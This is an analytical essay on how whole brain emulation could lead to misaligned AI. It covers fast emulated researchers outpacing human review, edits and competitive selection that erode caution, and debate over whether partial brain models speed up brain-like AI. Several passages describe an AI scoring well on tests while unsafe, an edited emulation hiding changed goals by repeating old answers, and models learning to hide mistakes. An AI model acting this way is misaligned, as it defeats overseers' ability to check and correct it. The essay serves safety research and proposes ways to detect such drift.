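Suppose a company sets a thousand emulated researchers to work on AI. For this to produce a misaligned AI by accident, the company needs enough computing power to run the emulations fast, and they must do research about as well as the people they were copied from. Getting the AI to work must also take less time than making sure it has the right goals, and the company must deploy the AI before finishing its checks of those goals.

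The researchers' ability follows almost directly from the assumption that they are faithful copies, and their speed depends on the hardware surplus. The order in which they would do the work is much less certain. Salamon gives a general reason to expect trouble. Any intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a greater intelligence can rearrange it more deeply, as when we make laptops where our ancestors made chipped stone tools. Most very large changes would kill us, and the range of goals a mind could have seems far wider than the range found among animals. She compares designing a powerful AI that leaves human arrangements in place to threading a needle.

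This shows that few possible goals are safe, but it doesn't show how well researchers can find them when they try. A team that discovers a good method early might find the safety work fairly easy. But if the comparison with the needle is right, a team that doesn't think about goals at all is unlikely to get them right by luck.

It may seem that fast researchers must make matters worse. In fact speed alone changes nothing, because the people working on safety get faster too. Let C be the number of researcher-years needed to build the AI and S the number needed to make it safe. A company with N researchers runs them at k times human speed and assigns a fraction s of them to safety. The time each job takes, in calendar years, is

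building the AI: C / ((1 − s)Nk)

making it safe: S / (sNk)

Both times shrink by the same factor k, so whichever job would have finished first still does. The order can change if part of the safety work has to happen at human speed. If human supervisors need H years to review it, the total time for safety becomes S / (sNk) + H, and as k grows, H soon makes up most of that total.

In an invented example, building the AI takes 10,000 researcher-years and making it safe takes 5,000. The company has 1,000 researchers, half of them on each job, and the human review of the safety work takes three months however fast the researchers run. At ordinary speed, the AI would be ready after 20 years and the safety work after a little over 10. At 100 times human speed, the AI would be ready after 73 days and the safety work after 128, so the company would have a finished AI almost eight weeks before it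 had finished checking that the AI was safe.

Building an AI also has slow parts, because emulating the researchers doesn't speed up the computers they use to train and test their systems. If training took six months, the AI in this example would be ready after about 256 days, and the safety work would again be finished first. Salamon makes the related point that fast emulations would have more time to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. But supervisors can't review a trained AI until it exists, so how much protection slow training gives depends on how much of the checking they can do in advance.

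The company is most likely to miss the problem when humans review the work. A supervisor who goes home for the weekend misses more than six months of the researchers' subjective time. On Monday she can read a summary and the test results, but she can't read six months of work by a thousand people. If the AI has learned to do well on tests, as the bank's trading program learned to produce good records, its results will look much the same as a safe AI's.

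The emulated researchers might notice a danger that the company running them misses. They are as clever as the originals, and most of them presumably don't want a catastrophe. But how the company runs them could easily waste this advantage. If it restores a rested copy every Monday, a researcher who becomes alarmed on Thursday is replaced by a copy that has never seen the results that alarmed her. If the researchers are all copies of one person, they also share that person's blind spots, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than one opinion.

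The company could collect warning signs fairly easily. It could save every objection a copy raises before it restores her. It could show the full results to copies of several different people and ask each whether to continue. It could also measure the backlog of finished work that no human has reviewed. If this backlog grows every week, supervision is failing, and a manager can see that without understanding the AI.

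Whether the company could correct its mistake depends on how fast the AI improves. An AI that does research as well as its makers can work on its own design, and Salamon finds it plausible that it would rapidly surpass human abilities. If the AI improved slowly, the company would have time to notice the problem and switch it off.

### Editing away the values

A company that never builds a new AI could still turn its emulations into one by modifying them. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part disturbs others. Evolution improved the brain anyway through variation and selection, and she argues that the owners of emulations could do the same by trying changes and keeping those that work. They could then immediately copy any helpful change to every computer they owned.

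Shulman suggests changes to emulations that imitate drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expects most of them to do harm, but an owner can tolerate many failures. If one change in ten thousand helps, an owner who tries a million will find about a hundred that help.

By trial and error, the owner can keep changes that improve some measurement without understanding the brain, and output is the easiest thing to measure. If the emulated chip designer spends an hour a day rechecking her work and refuses to approve a design every few months, a change that dulls her anxiety will raise her output on every short test. The loss will show up only on the rare day when she would have been right to worry. An owner who tests only for output will therefore tend to keep changes that remove her caution.

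Obedience has a similar drawback. A designer who has become more obedient carries out a mistaken order as readily as a good one, and her managers may have been relying on her, perhaps without realising it, to tell them when they were wrong. She may also have become obedient because she no longer cares how things turn out. Managers who are tired of refusals might nonetheless regard her as safer.

All this assumes that changes to ability or obedience can alter values as a side effect. Some evidence for this comes from certain Parkinson's drugs, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine to help patients move. Some patients who take them become compulsive gamblers. Nobody knows how common these side effects would be in an emulation. If they are rare, a cautious owner might make a few useful changes and stop. The danger grows with the number of changes, because each new one acts on a brain that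 is already less like the original.

An emulation that has lost its values in this way is itself a misaligned AI. It can also help build another one by accident. If the company has edited its emulated AI researchers until they no longer worry, they are poor judges of whether the next AI is safe.

The company can miss a change in the designer's character if it tests only her work before approving an edit. It could catch this by saving a copy of her just before the edit, running both versions from that moment and putting them in the same situations. It could compare, for example, whether each version would report a friend's mistake or risk strangers' lives to meet a deadline. The unedited version could also interview the edited one, since people are often quick to notice when someone they know well has changed.

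The comparison can fail because the edited designer remembers how she used to answer such questions. If her new goals give her a reason to hide them, she can repeat her old answers. Long trials in which she has something to gain by behaving badly and doesn't know that anyone is watching would be more informative than interviews. At 100 times human speed, a trial lasting a subjective year takes less than four days, so a company would save very little time by skipping it.

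### Selection for output and loyalty

Commercial pressure might cause human values to disappear even if nobody edits a brain. Shulman (2010) argues that ordinary commercial pressure would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The process begins with an owner trying to avoid fatigue. The owner can start a fresh copy of a rested emulation for each short task and delete it when the task is done, rather than restoring her once a week. For a longer job, the owner lets her learn what she needs, saves her again and makes copies from that point. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for any task that takes less than about an hour.

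The method works much better if the copies don't mind being deleted. An owner who can copy people needs to find only one person who wouldn't mind, and there may be some. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that this is a different question from whether one copy should accept death because another exists. Still, some people might think of deletion as being like a night they can't remember, and others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

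The owner then trains thousands or even millions of copies by different methods, keeps those that perform best as the starting point for the next generation, and deletes the rest. Some of the methods will work only on the person who was emulated, so competitors can't use what the owner has learned. Her copies therefore pull further ahead of everyone else's with each generation.

The copies may also want to become more loyal to one another. Suppose an emulation cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into two copies. Because she cares about both equally, she has a selfish reason to agree to training that makes each copy care about the other as much as about itself.

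Competition then spreads loyal lineages. When pay barely covers the rent of a computer, an emulation that insists on staying alive between jobs costs more than one that doesn't, so a loyal lineage can outcompete the others. Its members are also harder to pirate, because they don't run off and sell copies of themselves. The lineage can keep the profits from its improvements without going to court, and spend them on more experiments.

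A government could forbid all this, but only within its own borders. Shulman uses Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one doubles every four weeks while regulations slow the other's doubling time to eight. After 24 weeks the first economy is eight times as large as the second. The cautious country might then drop its rules for fear of being overpowered. Superorganisms could also be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would see a war that killed 90% of their country's inhabitants as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies and might find them acceptable.

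At every stage, the copies that produce more or are more loyal to their own lineage win out. Concern for anyone else gives a copy no advantage, and it becomes a disadvantage whenever it leads the copy to turn down a profitable job. Both Salamon and Shulman refer to Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Salamon describes it as being about a world in which people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that usually come with them. In humans, a talent for negotiation tends to come with a liking for company and some sense of fairness. An employer who could buy the talent alone would have no commercial reason to pay for the rest. According to Shulman, Bostrom warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future.

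Shulman thinks superorganisms could more easily form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority strong enough to stop the competition, because their members trust one another. Superorganisms would therefore reduce the risk that competition destroys human values, but increase the risk that one power with bad values takes over everything. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence, since later ones would descend from them. An untrustworthy group would be more likely to choose the first emulations for how much work they produce.

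### Hanson's reply and what is left of the argument

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised Shulman's paper, which draws on Hanson's work on emulation. He accepts that cooperation can bring huge gains, but doubts that it requires shared values on anything like the scale Shulman has in mind. The cells of one body or the members of one firm may be very loyal, but species and nations are much less united, although they would also gain from cooperating. Hanson takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain over large groups.

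Hanson offers several reasons for the expense. A mind's values may be mixed up with everything else the mind does, so an owner can't necessarily store them in one small file and keep them fixed. Copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could be costly. An owner could prevent this by making every worker a brief copy of one central emulation. But then whatever the copies learned on the job would be lost unless their minds could somehow be merged, and one all-round worker would do each job less well than a specialist. He also suspects that people are already about as loyal to small teams as evolution could usefully make them, so that more loyalty would make them less mentally agile.

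Hanson's last objection is that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and the system worked without requiring them to share their neighbours' values. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He admits that this would favour people who peacefully accept such terms, but he thinks the effect would be much weaker than selection for devotion to a superorganism.

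These objections seriously weaken the idea that superorganisms would grow until one of them ruled the world, but they weaken less the idea that a single company could build a misaligned AI by accident. Hanson concedes that for any range of tasks there will be an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers are copies of the same intensely trained emulation, and that such copies would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. A company could have this kind of accident without ruling anything, if it had trained one emulation so hard that she no longer cared about outsiders and ran ten thousand copies of her in its AI laboratory.

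Hanson argues that an owner would struggle to keep a superorganism united, because copies in different jobs would drift apart and the drift would be hard to detect. If he is right, an accident is more likely, because the copies would also drift away from the person scanned, whose values the company was relying on. A careless owner would find it just as hard to keep a workforce humane.

Contracts don't remove the danger either. As Hanson says, they depend on a legal system that protects emulations from theft and slavery. A group that secretly runs copies on its own computers is outside that system. Contracts also don't reward concern for people who aren't parties to them. It is still an open question how strong the pressure is. If emulated workers earned well above the cost of their computers, their owners could afford to be kind and a little wasteful, as most employers can now.

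Gradual selection is harder to notice than a bad edit because no single step looks wrong. The owner compares each generation with the one before and sees a slightly better worker. Suppose each generation keeps 98% of the previous one's concern for outsiders, and the owner's tests can detect only a drop of 5% or more. The tests would miss every drop, and after fifty generations only 36% of the original concern would be left.

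The owner can fix the measurement problem by comparing every generation with the first. The owner still has the original saved copy, and can give the original and her latest descendant the same choices, including some in which helping a stranger takes time or money. A series of results would show a steady decline long before it became serious. The owner could also ask the original what she thinks of her descendants. But an owner with strong competitors may know about the decline and carry on, because a firm that went back to the first generation would lose fifty generations of improvements while its competitors kept theirs.

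## How unfinished emulations could lead to misaligned brain-like AI

A group could build a misaligned AI by accident without having a working emulation. It could use an incomplete model of the brain, or the methods for making one, to train an AI that is very capable but has no human motives. This could happen years before anyone emulates a person, and the group that trains the AI could be different from the one that studied the brain.

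Bostrom worried in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might produce brain-like AI instead, which he thought might be especially unsafe. He used the term "technology coupling" for cases where work on one technology tends to bring about another. An online explainer, *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*, goes further and calls it improbable that emulation would come first, because a better understanding of the brain would probably help people build brain-like AI.

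Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment theory, makes this case at length in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026). He thinks a true emulation would be very helpful, because the emulated person could become more intelligent and then help stop others from building a misaligned AI. But he thinks solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems involved would do harm, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

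His argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can't reach a full emulation without first being able to make partial ones.
2. Some partial emulations contain part of what makes human brains so capable.
3. AI developers can take those parts, or the methods for making them, and train them further.
4. The AI that results doesn't have human motives.

If all four are true, research aimed at emulation speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, even if the researchers are careful and never train an AI themselves.

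Benson-Tilsen uses "partial emulation" broadly enough to include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, or even a method for producing one. Under this definition, partial emulations will almost certainly come before whole brain emulation, but it is less obvious that they are dangerous, since a model of one neuron might contain nothing an AI developer wants.

### Why partial models would come first

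Scientists will probably spend many years able to model some of what a brain does and not the rest, because some features of the brain are much harder to study than others and they will overcome these difficulties at different times. Cells near the surface are easier to record than cells deep inside, and common types of cell are easier to study than rare ones. An electrical signal that lasts a millisecond may be easier to model than a change in gene activity that unfolds over hours. A team could in theory skip this partial stage, for example by spending twenty years on a scanner that produced nothing until it was finished and then captured a whole brain at once, but Benson-Tilsen thinks this very unlikely because the features differ so much in difficulty.

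Current emulations are unfinished. Shiu's model of the fly brain reproduces feeding and grooming circuits but cannot learn. The Allen Institute thinks researchers may reproduce how a small animal's brain works within several years, but says only that human emulation might happen in our lifetime.

One commenter on the post sees this gradual progress as an advantage. They argue that a sensible project would start with fruit flies, then move to mice and small primates, and compare each model with real animals, so it would find most of its mistakes long before emulating a human. The commenter also thinks an emulated mouse would never become a runaway AI, however long it ran.

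Benson-Tilsen replies that he worries about what others could do with the mouse model, rather than about the mouse itself. While the project worked up to larger brains, somebody else could enlarge the model's cortex many times over and train the result. The enlargement would have to be considerable, since a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and nobody knows whether a giant mouse cortex would learn anything remarkable. But the project would then move on to a monkey and perhaps a chimpanzee, and each step would make it harder to be sure that an enlarged version was harmless.

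Teams trying to emulate a brain have to simplify it, and to find out which simplifications work, they have to build and test models of its parts. In principle, a cautious team could avoid this by scanning every atom in a brain and simulating the atoms, which would require no theory of neurons. But this is impractical, since Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect affordable computers to track even every molecule before the next century. Even a team that avoided modelling parts would have developed tools that could copy a small piece of cortex as easily as a whole brain.

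Another shortcut is to model one neuron, or one small column of cortex, extremely well and then repeat the model across the brain. This could save an enormous amount of work if the columns are similar enough. Unfortunately, AI developers would also want a component that still works when it is repeated a million times. A sealed project could in principle keep such components to itself until it finished, though Benson-Tilsen doubts that any project could stay sealed for that long.

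### Why the ability might come without the motives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, debated the post with Benson-Tilsen in the comments. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning method. He thinks human drives come mainly from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which includes cell groups in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. In his view, the cortex works out how the world behaves and what to do, and the Steering Subsystem determines what the person finds rewarding, such as food or company.

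Suppose an AI company copies the brain's learning method but not its drives. The company still has to give the AI a goal, so it writes a scoring rule, just as the bank rewarded its trading program for recorded profit. The AI might then learn as flexibly as a person but pursue only a high score. If it found that harming people raised its score, no sympathy would restrain it.

If Byrnes is right, the learning method would also be easier to copy than the Steering Subsystem, because it is uniform and needs only one good description. He describes the Steering Subsystem as a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own peculiar job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so at that rate they would need several centuries to finish. A program doesn't need to feel lonely to write software, so AI companies have little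 reason to help with this research.

Byrnes's division of the brain is disputed, and ability and motives may be harder to separate than he believes. If learning depends heavily on curiosity, fear of embarrassment and the wish to please others, a developer who left these out might get an AI that learned poorly. Human cases suggest that the two can be separated to some extent. Neurologists have described patients who kept a normal or high IQ after damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes but began making disastrous decisions at work and at home. However, these patients had already spent decades learning how to behave, so their cases are weak evidence about a mind that never had the usual drives.

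Benson-Tilsen thinks that being safely human is a high bar, because a brain model missing any one of many features could end up with bad values. A research project starts with none of these features and adds them gradually, so the model would probably become useful before it had good values.

Byrnes thinks alignment requires less. He points out that every generation hands power to the next without a theory of how human values will develop over the following centuries. People try to raise children with good dispositions and then have to trust them. He thinks it is hard but possible to build an AI with a good disposition too. Benson-Tilsen answers that we can trust our successors because they are human, and that giving a new kind of mind good values is a completely different problem.

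Brain-like AI is hard to trust because its developers can't fully rely on either a person's history or an understanding of the design. A company that emulates a chip designer can ask people who knew her what she was like, and a company that designs an AI from simple, well-understood parts can at least explain why it included them. A company that copies a circuit from the brain because it happens to improve performance may be able to do neither. However, developers of today's language models can't explain most of what goes on inside them either, so brain-like AI may be no harder to align than language models, its most likely competitor.

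A brain-like design might reduce the risk of misalignment. Some people have argued that neuroscience could make AI systems more human-like, but *Digital people could make AI safer* expresses scepticism about this. Much depends on which parts of the brain the developers copy.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A team that can't measure the rule by which synapses change with experience could instead use machine learning to adjust the unknown numbers until the whole model performs well.

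Zanichelli and colleagues prefer to infer how neurons work from their structure, but they accept that models with very few biological assumptions might work well for small animals, from which scientists can collect plenty of recordings. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, would rely much more on training. It would divide a brain into modules and assign a neural network to each. The networks would learn together to reproduce both the data from their own regions and signals from the whole brain, such as electrical activity recorded from the scalp.

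Benson-Tilsen argues that this kind of training will usually add ability faster than it adds human likeness. A very small example shows why. Suppose a brain model has two unknown numbers, a and b, whose true values in the person are 3 and 7, and her performance at work depends only on their sum:

a + b = 10

Training might settle on a = 5 and b = 5, which does the job perfectly. But suppose that her willingness to report a friend's mistake depends on b − a, which is 4 in the real person and 0 in the trained model. Further training on her job would never reveal the error, because both versions do the job equally well.

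A brain model would have trillions of unknown numbers, and far more combinations of them would make it competent than would make it competent in the same way as one particular person. The team could reduce the problem by training the model to match the person as well as to do her job. But good data on a person are scarce and expensive, whereas a computer can check millions of times a day whether a program runs or a circuit design works. The model could also learn to imitate the person without working as her brain does, just as language models can imitate human writing well without working like a human brain. Benson-Tilsen expects that such imitations won't always behave as a person would in new situations.

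Experiments on flies give some grounds for optimism. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and set the unknown numbers by training it to detect movement in videos. Many of its simulated neurons responded much as real ones do, although the training used no recordings of neurons. In the small example, if the wiring map shows that a is 3, training on the sum has to find that b is 7. A good map therefore makes it safer to fill the remaining gaps by training.

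This may not extend far to people. Lappalainen and colleagues knew roughly what the circuit was for and could check the result against many earlier experiments on flies. Nobody could name one task that a chip designer's whole brain exists to perform. In another 2024 study, Cowley and colleagues trained a model to match the courtship behaviour of male flies, including flies in which they had silenced particular types of neuron. This method also gives much better information than training on a task, but nobody can silence one type of neuron after another in a human volunteer.

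### A person for thirty seconds

Benson-Tilsen imagines a model that behaves just like a human for about 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else. Suppose a team scans a chip designer's brain and gets the wiring and the fast electrical signals right, but doesn't know how her synapses change. The team trains a substitute learning rule and scores it by how well the model designs chips.

In the first half-minute, the substitute rule has barely changed the model. The model's behavior still depends almost entirely on connections the team copied from the designer, so it greets her colleagues by name and makes her usual jokes. Then a colleague points out a mistake in one of its designs. The real designer would have been embarrassed and checked her work more carefully the following week. The substitute rule strengthens whatever tends to raise the score, so the model might learn to hide its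 mistakes if that works as well as avoiding them.

One such lesson makes little difference, but after a subjective year the substitute rule has shaped much of the model's knowledge and motivations, and the connections copied from the designer have less and less influence. The model may also have become much better at designing chips, so its owners are pleased with it.

The team could easily miss the change. If it restores the same saved copy before every test, it only ever tests the first half-minute. A fast model can complete longer trials quickly, but it is hard to know what to compare the results with. Some change is normal, because the real designer would also have changed slightly in a year, and two perfect copies of her would drift apart. But the scan destroyed her brain, so nobody can observe how she would have changed. The team could ask her friends or use records of how other people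 respond to similar experiences, and it could at least rule out changes that would be bizarre in anyone.

A team could avoid this problem by modeling only the brain's fast electrical activity, leaving out the slow changes, and restarting the model every minute or so. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be fairly safe but not very useful, because the model couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. He guesses it would be about as useful as a modern language model.

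He may underestimate how much thinking people can do with what is already in their heads. A circuit designer, for example, could spot the fault in an unfamiliar circuit without learning anything new. Another commenter expects early models to imitate people for short periods, and suggests that many short runs could cooperate on longer problems. Benson-Tilsen asked in reply whether any arrangement of humans running for 30 seconds each could plausibly save the world within five years, and how they would improve on existing AI. The answer also affects the danger, because owners would be less tempted to add an artificial learning rule to a short-lived model that can't do much for them. A model that could work for a whole afternoon would be a more valuable starting point, so they would be more tempted to extend it.

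### What a wiring map gives away

Byrnes agrees that an organisation whose goal is a true human emulation would probably do more harm than good, but he disagrees about one part of the work, connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Benson-Tilsen's post cites Byrnes's 2023 article *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future).

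Byrnes argues that a connectome shows a brain at a single moment. Somebody with enough skill might read from it what an animal knew when it died, but not how the animal learned it. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. The ability to work out things that nobody has worked out before would make brain-like AI dangerous, but a connectome doesn't record the process behind that ability.

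He adds that anyone who wants to understand the cortex can already use tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, public atlases showing which genes are active in its cells, and the MICrONS data. He thinks the cortex repeats much the same design throughout, so a small laboratory can learn about it by studying one patch in more detail than a project to map the whole brain would. AI developers would therefore learn very little from a complete map that they couldn't find out already.

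The Steering Subsystem is different because its thousands of groups of neurons do not share one design. A map could show how they connect and which are most important to study. Byrnes hopes this would help explain human kindness and compassion well enough to build something similar into an AI. He expects it to take a long time. The aim would be to develop the methods now and have a basic human connectome by about 2040 or 2050, after which researchers might need years to make sense of it.

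Byrnes has a more general reason for choosing this work. Building a brain-like AI requires a powerful learning method, so somebody is bound to look for one. But a company can build such an AI without understanding human drives, and that research may never happen unless people who care about safety do it. He thinks researchers often overlook this difference when they try to justify risky research. They publish a discovery because aligning AI requires it, without noticing that building AI at all requires it too and that someone would have published it in time anyway.

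Benson-Tilsen concedes that his argument is not mainly about connectomics, that a connectome alone wouldn't produce an emulation, and that he believes Byrnes's case "a little bit". But he thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. A map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and the human cortex may differ enough from the mouse cortex to give AI developers new ideas.

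Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the work would solve alignment. An AI that learns and rewrites itself needs values that last through these changes, a property known as reflective stability. He thinks research on drives is fairly safe because it avoids studying how intelligence works, but that for the same reason it probably can't explain what keeps a mind's values stable. If he is right, Byrnes's project might describe human compassion very well without showing how to preserve it in a more intelligent AI.

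Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree most about how to treat a plausible exception. Benson-Tilsen compares funding such research to shopping for a used car. There is probably a good deal on the lot, but a buyer who can't recognise it should go elsewhere. He says AI safety researchers have often promised large benefits in return for slightly faster AI progress, and their funders often couldn't tell which promises were good. Byrnes accepts that the record is bad but thinks people still have to examine each proposal. He points out that Benson-Tilsen's standard would have ruled out a well-known theoretical paper Benson-Tilsen co-wrote on how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said that in hindsight the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

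The disagreement is partly about timing. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI with the full range of human abilities is more likely than not to take over twenty years to arrive, and he hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it. As a rough illustration, he says he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks such AI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within twenty years, and he regards a long worldwide pause as extremely unlikely. Mapping the brain is less risky if there will be no pause for it to shorten.

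Byrnes's point about snapshots seems strong against the claim that a wiring map alone would transform AI. It is weaker when the map is part of a larger emulation programme, which would also collect what a connectome leaves out by recording living brains and studying how synapses change. A project that wanted only the Steering Subsystem might do better to map the hypothalamus and brainstem in detail and leave most of the cortex unmapped. This would lose some information about how drives guide learning, but it would give AI developers less to work with.

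### Whether AI developers could use a brain they did not understand

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that people can copy a brain without knowing why it is intelligent, an emulation project might teach AI developers very little. A commenter on the 2026 post makes a similar point about language models. Their developers can inspect every number inside them, but this hasn't led to a general theory of intelligence, and a perfect recording of a brain might not either.

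Byrnes thinks that emulation without understanding is impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed by simulating the individual transistors in a chip. Programmers run old games quickly by reproducing the machine's logic instead, so they have to know what that logic is. Schons, an emulation enthusiast, expects people to come to understand brains by building them in software.

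If Byrnes and Schons are right, a project that is close to emulating a human brain will have learned a lot about how the brain produces intelligence. AI developers could then use those ideas without copying a brain. Byrnes uses his point about Pong to argue that nobody needs to fear people copying a brain without understanding how it works, but it also suggests that serious emulation research leads to the kind of knowledge he and Benson-Tilsen fear most.

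If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, developers might still be able to use the model itself. They train language models without understanding them, and they could try the same with a piece of simulated cortex. But even the simplified human-sized network that Lu and colleagues built runs far slower than real time. Training means running a model a huge number of times, so a slow model that nobody knows how to simplify would be much less convenient to train. The danger would be greater if researchers understood just enough to discard the details that take a lot of computation while keeping what makes the brain capable.

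### How much AI developers need from neuroscience

AI developers have taken some valuable ideas from the study of brains. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the artificial neuron, a simplified version of a real one. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network based on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, and later networks for recognising images used a similar arrangement. Neuroscientists have also taken ideas from AI. Computer scientists, partly inspired by psychologists' experiments on animals, developed a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, which neuroscientists later used to explain the activity of dopamine neurons.

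These were broad principles, and none required a detailed brain map. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on machine translation in 2017 and owes little to recent neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. He doesn't think this hurts his argument, because neuroscientists haven't yet made enough progress to offer much. We can't tell from the historical record whether he is right, because it would look the same if detailed knowledge of the brain were useless to AI developers or if it were very useful but nobody had it yet.

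Another objection is that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research. One commenter argues that if governments ban advanced AI research, nobody could exploit partial emulations, and if they allow it, the companies will build superhuman AI anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also concludes that emulations, including simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. If so, AI companies would have little use for parts of them.

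Benson-Tilsen replies that people who want to use emulation to make AI safer can't easily raise this objection. Their plan makes sense only if an emulated human could do something important that existing AI can't. Whoever builds one must therefore put that ability into a computer, and probably some of it before the emulation is complete. He also thinks a ban on AI research wouldn't stop all of it. If governments shut down the large AI laboratories, an emulation project might become one of the few places where people are still discovering new ways to make computers intelligent.

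This is a good reply to supporters of emulation but a weaker one to people who doubt that emulation matters. They can consistently say that neither partial nor full emulations will add much. The faster AI built from scratch improves, the more likely they are to be right.

### Flourish and the demand for the brain's methods

At least some investors think that AI developers can still learn from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a June 2026 WIRED report that a start-up called Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. The other investors included GV (the investment arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet), Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio.

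Flourish wants to develop brain-inspired AI that needs much less power than large language models. It claims that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. But the brain's efficiency may depend on its living cells, so copying its methods might not save energy on an ordinary chip. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. He says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and a similar amount of money.

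The funding is good evidence of demand. By the Wellcome Trust's estimate, $500 million would be more than enough to image a whole mouse brain, though not to pay people to proofread the map. If emulation researchers published a cheaper way to measure how neurons learn, Flourish would have the motive and the money to try it. Investors often fund ideas that fail, so the funding isn't evidence that the brain has a single core algorithm or that anyone is close to finding it.

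A better test would compare two AI systems trained on the same data with the same amount of computing, differing only in one feature that one system's developers took from detailed brain data. If the system with that feature learned much faster, and its advantage grew with its size, the case for worrying about partial emulations would be considerably stronger. If well-funded teams repeatedly failed to find such a feature, the case would be weaker, though the failures might also mean that the teams had the wrong data.

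Benson-Tilsen also considers what would happen if a company such as Flourish found the dangerous methods first but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to give away, and it might be worth racing to finish a human emulation.

People who turn brain research into dangerous AI may think they are making the world safer. Byrnes describes a researcher who moved from a university to an AI safety training programme and then to a safety nonprofit, while trying to invent a more powerful kind of AI. Byrnes believes that the man is sincere but that his work is very harmful, and compares such researchers to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power and renewable energy projects. A funder who screened only for bad motives would probably fund a researcher like this.

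## How long the period of danger lasts

A well-meaning funder who backed the wrong line of brain research could begin the period of danger years before anyone emulated a person. The total risk would depend on how long that period lasted. If a reckless group had a 1% chance each year of building a misaligned AI, the chance of avoiding one would be 90% over ten years, 61% over fifty and 37% over a century.

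### When it begins and what could end it

The period of danger begins when a reckless group could first use emulation technology to build advanced AI, whether or not it tries, and ends when something reliably prevents such a group from building it.

For full emulations, the period begins when a reckless group has a working emulation and enough computers to run copies of it that work on AI. This may be well after the first emulation is built. If a careful group builds it and guards its files, the danger from other groups starts only when a less careful one catches up. The careful group's lead is the calendar time between these two events.

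The period begins earlier for partial emulations, because an AI developer needs only a useful piece of a brain model or the method for making one. If developers could train a powerful AI from a model of the cortex in 2040, and the first human emulation worked in 2055, the danger from partial emulations would begin fifteen years before that first emulation. People might also not notice when it begins. An emulated person would be world news unless somebody kept her secret, but a neuron model good enough to be dangerous might look like any other result in a neuroscience journal.

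An AI known to be safe could end the period of danger, but only if it could stop others from building unsafe ones. Governments could also end it by controlling everyone able to build an unsafe AI, though the danger would return if their control lapsed. The period could also end if research stopped permanently, but a ten-year ban would only postpone the danger, and any group that resumed work afterwards would have better computers.

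The period may also never begin, at least for full emulations. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 collection of expert forecasts, concludes that emulations, if they come at all, will probably come in the distant future or after AI with the full range of human abilities, and that AI could speed up their arrival. If that earlier AI were safe and able to restrain reckless groups, those groups could do little harm with emulations. If it were powerful and misaligned, unfriendly AI would already exist. Emulation would add a new period of danger mainly if the earlier AI could help with brain research but couldn't control what people did with the results.

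### What a lead is worth

A careful group might finish its safety work before anyone else had emulations. In the talk she prepared with Shulman, Salamon points out that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leader in a race for AI had a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures, compared with the roughly 5,000 years that people have been writing.

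The leader would have to spend this time on safety, and it would need a rough idea of how long it had. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and some American officials had expected it to last much longer. A group that expects a ten-year lead might reasonably plan to build its AI in the first seven years and test it in the last three, then find in the fifth year that a rival has caught up.

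One objection is that emulation speeds up the rivals too. A reckless group that was likely to finish first at human speed is still likely to do so when both groups work a thousand times faster. The careful group gains an advantage only if it has a lead in emulation, and getting that lead might be as hard as solving the safety problem without emulation.

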